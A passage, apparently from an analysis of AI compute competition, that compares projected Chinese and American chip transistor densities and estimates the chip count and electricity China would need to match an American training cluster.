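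If ASML's timetable is right, Chinese EUV would arrive too late to help meet the earlier dates. LogicFolding could help sooner, but Nvidia also plans to stack logic. Huawei aims for 400 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, while Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's Feynman could exceed 500 million in 2028 if both of its layers use TSMC's 1.6 nm process.

China would also need a very large advantage in electricity, because its chips use much more of it. Matching the middle American run would take about 26 million H100e of Ascends at 25% utilization. Even if these chips did twice as much work per watt as those at Horinger, they would draw about 27 GW, more than five times as much as the American cluster.
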